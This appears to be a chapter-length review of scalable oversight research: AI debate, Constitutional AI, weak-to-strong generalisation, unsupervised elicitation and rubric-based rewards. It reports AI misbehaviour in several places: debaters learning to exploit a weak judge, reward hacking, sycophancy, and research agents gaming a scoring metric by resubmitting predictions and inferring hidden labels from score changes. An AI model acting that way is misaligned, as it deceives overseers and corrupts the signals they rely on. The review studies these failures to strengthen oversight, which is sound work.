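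Irving and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically as DEBATE = PSPACE. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Computer scientists believe these include many problems whose answers such a judge could not verify with only one expert's help. Real debaters are imperfect, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater then has nothing specific for the judge to check.

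The 2018 proposal included only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, so the evidence about arguments in ordinary language came later.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard QuALITY questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story each question was about and argued for opposite answers. The judge did not see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

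The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Method | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge has the full text | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

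People who judged after a debate did almost as well as people who read the whole story. They also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. Keeping only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A developer could use those judgements as labels and send the other questions to experts. Asking the debaters questions did not make human judges more accurate.

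Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the model defending the truth gained more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. More persuasive models therefore need not make a judge less accurate if the judge hears both sides, at least when checked quotations limit what the debaters can invent.

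This result depends heavily on the quotations, because without them the losing side could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was better access to the text, whereas a very capable model would also reason better than its developer.

### Where debate made little difference

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested that second kind of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions on reading, maths, science, logic and images. In six of the nine, the judges saw the same information as the debaters but were usually weaker models. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models took turns as judge.

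Debate beat consultancy in every kind of task. Its advantage over giving the judge no help was much less consistent. These are the results for text questions on which the judge and the debaters had the same information:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

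The two middle rows are the closest to the case of a person supervising a somewhat stronger model, and they show at most a small benefit. On reading questions, every judge did best when it could read the passage itself. Adding rounds of debate did not help, and stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, as they would in practice. A judge questioning a single consultant was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Debate made judges much better at rejecting the strong model's wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

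A judge's accuracy doesn't always show how useful its verdicts are for training. Suppose a consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge always agrees. The judge is then also right 84% of the time, but right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is right 83.6% of the time. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but only the second rewards right answers more often than wrong ones.

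The researchers remained optimistic because they had prompted existing models to debate without training them to win, and because the judges had probably seen far more ordinary questions than debates in training. Both reasons are fair responses to a weak result, but the case for debate still depends on training experiments.

### Replacing the labeller with a model

Critics and debaters help a judge who still has to read and decide. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, goes further and uses a model to make the comparisons. A well-known early version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make models less harmful. It has five steps:

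1. A model trained to be helpful answers prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticises its answer using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and revises it. It repeats this several times.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the revised answers directly.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which one better fits a principle.
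5. A reward model learns from these judgements together with people's comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

The labels in the fourth step are probabilities. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label fits best when the better answer's reward is about 0.4 higher, so the limit kept any one comparison from pushing the two rewards far apart.

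People wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness, but did not label any answers for harmlessness. This moves human judgement from individual answers to general rules, which saves labour but relies on the model to apply the rules as intended.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one policy on human preferences and another on the preferences of a larger model, then asked people to compare the results.

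| Task | AI feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | Human feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | AI feedback preferred to human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

In a test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after supervised fine-tuning alone. AI labels were therefore a good and much cheaper substitute for human ones. But people could judge answers well on all three tasks, and in the main experiments the model giving feedback was larger than the one receiving it. The results support the improvement claim, since AI feedback is cheaper, but they don't show that it can supervise a model stronger than the one giving it.

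Current post-training pipelines often use either human or AI feedback, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Human labels are expensive and often describe answers from an earlier version of the model, while AI labels can be unreliable and open to exploitation. DeepSeek used AI labels, the cheaper option, for R1's helpfulness reward and kept that training short to avoid reward hacking.

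### Using debate as a training signal

A debater with a reason to expose exploits might protect an AI judge that is easy to exploit. Researchers have started to test this by training models on the outcomes of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the early results from debate training. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) then provided the first evidence that debate leads to less reward hacking than standard AI feedback.

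These results answer part of the objection that earlier work only prompted models to debate. They do not yet cover the tasks that need debate most, which are those without an automatic check, since a developer can usually train on the check itself when one exists. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* leaves those tasks to future work, along with making judges harder to exploit.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the labels rather than the trained policy. A weaker judge scored a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer, and the study concludes that debate helps. This task is closer than a quiz to the judging that RLHF requires, because the judge has to assess answers the stronger model produced itself.

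Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both and found that people corrected their judgements while the weaker models did not. Each human participant judged only one debate, so earlier ones could not influence the verdict. Khan and colleagues had also found that people were better judges than models with every method they tried. Kenton and colleagues used models in place of people, so their results may understate how much debate helps a human judge. The difference is also a problem for developers who want to automate the judge, since a weak model may gain little from the arguments.

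*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues against relying on debate because people have their own weaknesses as judges. Its debate speeches keep the evidence and the conclusion fixed while changing how the speaker connects them, which separates the effect of presentation from the effect of the facts. People could become more accurate on average after a debate and still be swayed by presentation, and training would then reward debaters for finding the most effective presentation.

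People using AI still usually consult a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. In a 2023 experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

### How success falls as the gap in ability grows

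Scalable oversight has to work for models much more capable than those in these experiments, so how quickly it weakens matters as much as how accurate it is now. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player has one Elo rating for general ability and another for the specific game. The game rating rises with general ability but is flat at both ends, because very weak models cannot play the game and very strong ones cannot improve further.

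The study also considers nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. The usual Elo formula illustrates the trade-off. If the overseer is g points weaker but the rules of the game give it an advantage worth a points, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((g − a)/400)).

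For a total gap of 400 points, divided into equal steps that succeed or fail independently, the formula gives these chances:

| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer, and even then too many steps reduce the chance that all of them succeed.

Engels estimated the success of nested oversight in four games, again at a general gap of 400 points:

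| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far but still failed in almost half of cases, and all the success rates fell further for stronger systems. The low rate for Backdoor Code is a particular concern because developers increasingly rely on models to write and review software. These percentages depend on the rules of each game and on how well its ratings can predict results for larger gaps, and they are not error rates for preference labels.

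Supporters can reply that a developer doesn't have to accept a gap of 400 points. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, the overseer can improve at the same pace. Leike makes a similar argument for the whole field, saying that people need to supervise only a system slightly better than themselves at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. That system could then help supervise its successors. He accepts that good alignment research is itself hard to recognise, so people would face one of the hardest judging tasks early in the plan. The plan also requires developers to limit how much more capable each new model is than its overseer.

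### When models make the same mistakes

A capable AI judge may still miss a model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected by chance, and finds that the overlap grows as models become more capable. In a preliminary analysis, instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, strengthened this trend.

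Suppose a policy and an AI judge each get 90% of questions right, and the judge notices any mistake on a question it could have answered correctly. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of questions, so the judge misses one in ten of the policy's mistakes. If both fail on 6% of questions, the judge misses six in ten. The judge is 90% accurate in both cases, so a developer who tested only its accuracy would not see the difference.

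A simple measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where the two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. In the example, chance agreement is 82%. With the larger overlap, observed agreement is 92%, which gives a similarity of 0.56.

Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own. Kenton and colleagues found that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that the judges preferred models from their own family. Constitutional AI and similar methods risk this bias whenever the policy and the judge come from the same base model.

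Part of the trend could have a harmless explanation. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly the hardest or most ambiguous ones, so we should expect some overlap. Developers can also reduce the risk by using judges from different companies, or by training critics on planted errors that the policy tends to miss. Adding more judges helps much less if they have similar training. In the example with the larger overlap, a second AI judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first would catch none of the six errors the first one missed. A person who recognised only 30% of those errors would catch about two, despite being a weaker judge overall.

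## Learning from labels weaker than the model

Critics, debate and AI judges all aim to make labels more accurate. Another approach accepts that some labels will be wrong and relies on the model to learn the intended behaviour despite the errors. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned the difference between secure and insecure code in pretraining. Labels might then only need to show the model that this difference matters, and it could apply the distinction to programs its labellers can't follow.

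The model may learn to predict its labellers' judgements instead of the correct answers. If reviewers miss subtle security flaws, they will label some insecure code as secure, so their labels will match what looks secure to a reviewer better than what is secure. Because training rewards matching the labels, it favours learning the reviewers' judgements, including their mistakes.

Suppose labels are right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A model that copies them also gets 60 right. If it reverses 5 of the right labels and 20 of the wrong ones, it gets 75 right. A model does better than its labels only if it reverses more wrong labels than right ones. When a stronger model does this after training on a weaker supervisor's labels, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

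### A small model supervising a large one

Testing this with people would require a model that clearly outperforms them and an answer key they don't have. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the person's place. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and followed three steps:

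1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

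If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A model that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues tested models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from training directly on weak labels | Most useful addition |
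|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

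Nearly every student outperformed its supervisor, even though training only pushed the student to match the supervisor's labels. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions and less of it in chess.

The confidence term adds a second training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. This reduces the pressure on the student to change confident predictions to match the labels. In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results by using the small model to train a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped little on language questions and not at all in reward modelling. No method worked everywhere, and they describe their methods as proofs of concept.

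### Why the reward-modelling result matters most for RLHF

In RLHF, the policy learns from people's comparisons through the reward model, so the reward-modelling result comes closest to testing the judgement claim. For example, if the weak score is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 10% means the reward model is right 62% of the time. The policy then trains against that reward model, although the same base model could have supported one that is right 80% of the time.

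In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike calls this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because strong models would use far less of their ability than they could. He cautions that the argument is an analogy, since people differ from small models. He also notes that people were not yet weak supervisors when he spoke, because they could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

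The experiment has two further limits. The "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so a perfect score would have meant recovering ordinary human judgement from a poor copy of it, not surpassing it. Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy and never trained a policy against the model. A reward model with a high PGR could still fail under optimisation, as some of the more accurate judges of Reddit stories did.

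Nobody has established why reward modelling did so much worse than language questions. Extra training on the conversations, using every reply regardless of which one people had preferred, improved the results. This suggests that the idea of a better reply was less prominent in the base model than, for example, the idea of a correct science answer. Combined with stopping at the best moment, the extra training raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

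### When the model copies its labeller's mistakes

Stopping early helped because students gradually learned their supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language questions, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have added 15 points to PGR. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis and warns against training on weak labels for too long. Its error bounds depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well the weak model's confidence matches that accuracy.

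How much a student gains also depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Burns and colleagues built a case in which the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors tend to cancel out.

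They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

Large models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they may predict people's mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues list this as one of two main differences between their experiment and people supervising stronger models. Their student models had not been trained to imitate small models, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. That trend is encouraging, but it could reverse with human labellers, because a model that has already learned that people tend to approve of confident, flattering answers needs very few labels to learn that these labellers do too.

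The other difference is that the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to those in the tests, with good human answers. A model's knowledge of things no person has written down may be harder to draw out. The researchers partly tested this with image models pretrained without category labels. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. So weak labels can draw out knowledge that was not expressed as answers in the pretraining data, though the test used ordinary objects that people recognise easily.

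In a related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only the tasks they can judge reliably and hope the model will also do better on harder ones. In the chess experiments, models trained only on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels on easy tasks therefore do not fully replace judgement on hard ones.

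### Letting the model supply its own labels

If labels only point to something the model already represents, it may be possible to do without them. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out a model's knowledge of a task with no outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximisation, which searches for the set of labels that best fit together according to the base model. The score for a set of labels is

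α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. The coefficient α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

Suppose four claims are to be labeled true or false: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking its tests, and hacking the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. To be consistent, the labels must mark exactly one claim in each pair as true. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless scores high because both labels follow from the same idea of harmlessness, which makes each easier to predict from the other. Marking honesty and test hacking as more harmless is just as consistent,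 but it scores lower because the labels don't predict each other.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions that result. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, less often as the search goes on. This lets it recover from bad early labels. In one test, starting with labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

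Wen, Ankner and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the labels the method had found.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Crowdworkers | 65.5% | 68.0% |
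| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The blog task is the closest to supervising a model that outperforms people. Human annotators got only about 60% of the test questions right, and their labels did not bring out the model's full ability. In the third task, the answer key was the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person, so the result shows that the model's labels predicted a group's opinion better than individual labels did, but not that the model was better than people at identifying what is helpful.

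The structure of the errors mattered here too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that the model's own labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, whereas Burns and colleagues had found random errors easier to overcome than a weak supervisor's. One possible explanation is that a model's own errors mostly fall on questions it would have got wrong anyway, so learning them does little damage. The comparison by Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used labelled examples in a prompt, where there are far fewer of them to average out random errors.

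#### An assistant trained without human preference labels

To test the method on a commercial model, the researchers had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

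The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Its chat scores also rose 2.5 times as fast. The researchers suspect the human labels were better for maths and code, where there is usually a clear right answer.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can replace preference labels for ordinary assistance. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from people, so any preference the reward models share would have raised the scores without improving the answers. People also chose the standard of being helpful, harmless and honest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect that developers will need people to write such standards and check that the model interprets them as intended.

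#### Where the method fails

The method can't teach a model a rule that nothing in the task suggests. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of the two. When the model was asked only which poem was better, its answers were no more accurate than chance. A few human labels would have revealed the rule.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain both the successes and this failure. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviour across different questions, and shows that maximising it favours the answers that are simplest to describe given what the model learned in pretraining. This is useful if pretraining captured the concept the developer wants, but not for preferences that are unusual, private or new, which are often the reason for collecting human feedback.

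### When something else stands out more than the truth

A model may have the information to answer truthfully but still follow another, more prominent pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that ordinary benchmarks hide this problem because truth is usually the most prominent difference between their answers. They built harder tests and used them to evaluate several methods, including a lower-compute relative of internal coherence maximisation and an easy-to-hard method trained on simple number comparisons.

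In one test, each maths problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate, because some of their predictions followed the character's opinion. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

The researchers also trained the methods on command-line instructions that were all or nearly all safe, as they would be for a developer looking for rare attacks. Methods that expect a balanced mix of safe and unsafe instructions can then separate the examples by some feature other than safety. A final test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method reliably did well on any of these problems,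 and combining methods only partly helped.

These small models answered without written reasoning, so their failure rates may not apply to current assistants. But the first test closely resembles sycophancy, a fault that human feedback also encourages. Replacing labellers with the model's own judgement removes the labellers' mistakes from the labels, but the model can still predict what people like to hear.

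### Unfamiliar data and untrustworthy labels

Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on the same kind of data that the supervisors later labelled. Human experts often have to judge less familiar data, such as scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image model on clear photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than its weak supervisor.

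Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. The best supervisor usually got the most weight, even though the model had no information about which one was best. The researchers also tried RAVEN on preferences, using supervisors trained on helpfulness comparisons to label harmlessness comparisons. RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33% in alignment tests judged by GPT-4o. It still needs at least one supervisor that performs adequately on the new data, and it can't help much if all of them make the same mistake.

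Another approach is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was right from the model's internal activity as it finished the answer. They trained the network on one labelled benchmark, then used it to select labels on others with the same format. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. Training on them was statistically as good as training on the same number of correct labels in five of eight cases, and better in one.

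The study also shows that PGR can overstate how much a method helps. In one case the weak model scored 43.1%, and the strong model scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The PGR for the unfiltered labels is 83%, but most of that comes from the strong model's higher score before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains from that earlier score, and by their measure the unfiltered labels recovered only 12% of the possible gain. Filtering the labels raised the score to 80.9% and the recovery to 96%.

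The filter worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the labeller's internal activity, which a developer can access for a model but not for a person. A developer could try to predict human errors from other information, such as how long a labeller took, but these experiments don't show that this would work as well.

### AI agents that search for better methods

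Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI agents can also look for ways to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. On a set of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

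This result may not overturn the poor one for reward modelling, even though chat preferences are the same kind of data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new sets of maths and coding problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code, where the strong model's untrained judgements were much less accurate.

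A further test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system and one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 78% in the original experiment. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the weak model prefers answer A, its labels on similar examples are right 60% of the time, and the strong model gives A a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability is

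(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%,

so the strong model's doubts reverse the label. If the strong model had no opinion and gave A a 50% chance, the result would be 60%, and the weak label would stand.

Something close to this happened with Sonnet 4. Its base model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels, and the method improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. Letting it reason first might produce stronger preferences, but they have not tested this.

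## Replacing preference labels with tests and rubrics

Weak-to-strong training still needs a judge, who may be wrong, to label each example. For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with an automatic check. Training with these checks, known as verifiable rewards, accounts for most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning compute. For work with no single right answer, developers have started to use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. With both methods, people define good work in advance instead of judging each output, so the methods might keep working after people can no longer tell which of two outputs is better.

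### Learning from a group of checked answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. To decide whether an answer did better than expected, PPO normally uses a second model, often as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question.
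2. A program scores each answer for correctness and, with equal weight, for following the required format.
3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, so that only correctness separates them, and 4 are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages depend on how many answers are right:

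| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

During this training, R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its reasoning also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

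A labeller has to follow two solutions to compare them, but a program can check final answers with only an answer key, so the policy can earn reward for reasoning that nobody on the project could have judged or written. Where the check is reliable, labellers' ability no longer limits training, though the RL ceiling still applies. A reliable check also stays accurate as the policy changes, unlike a reward model. DeepSeek used a very small KL penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its base model. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking.

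Training on checkable answers improved R1's reasoning much more than the qualities people prefer in a reply. The first reinforcement learning stage, which concentrated on reasoning, raised R1's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of users' preferences, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell. In the final stage, which added preference rewards, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose by less than two points. Some of that AlpacaEval gain may come from how DeepSeek made its preference data, since DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, but the two kinds of reward clearly had different effects.

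### Turning expert criteria into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended this kind of training to medicine and science questions that need a written explanation. Each question has its own rubric, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

A rubric whose only criterion is a match with the known answer gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

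One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one about a common pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues weighted these four types 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 in training, so the maximum score is 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the optional one scores 94%. An answer that correctly applies the formula to the patient's data but recommends the full 780 milliequivalents could still score 32%. GRPO would make that answer more probable if the rest of its group scored lower.

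The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen model's answers. In the best version, the grader gave one overall score based on the whole rubric instead of adding up weights. This version did up to 31% better on HealthBench than training on a grader's score out of 10 with no rubric. A similar model for science did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

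HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues also used part of it for training and tested the resulting models on 1,000 other conversations:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score out of 10, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
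| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric scored 12 points above the plain score. Giving the grader a reference answer to compare with accounted for 7.8 of those points, and the checklist added a smaller amount. Models could write criteria about as well as people if they had a reference answer to work from.

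GPT-4o-mini graded the models both during training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain could reflect what that grader tends to score highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that test has known answers.

### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

A rubric still needs a judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer met and those it did not. Physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and the grader agreed with them about as often.

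Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the harshest and most lenient physicians would change little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer cases would help, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

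Other comparisons have mixed results. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers online consultations in China, three model judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested graders on 52 English cases and found F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of criterion. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with a human rater on whether a doctor had asked about a specific symptom or fact, but agreed less on diagnostic reasoning and treatment plans. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

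### Mistakes that no criterion covers

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it has. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what rubrics miss. They took model answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and planted a single error in each, such as a wrong dose or an overlooked drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about as well as the safe original.

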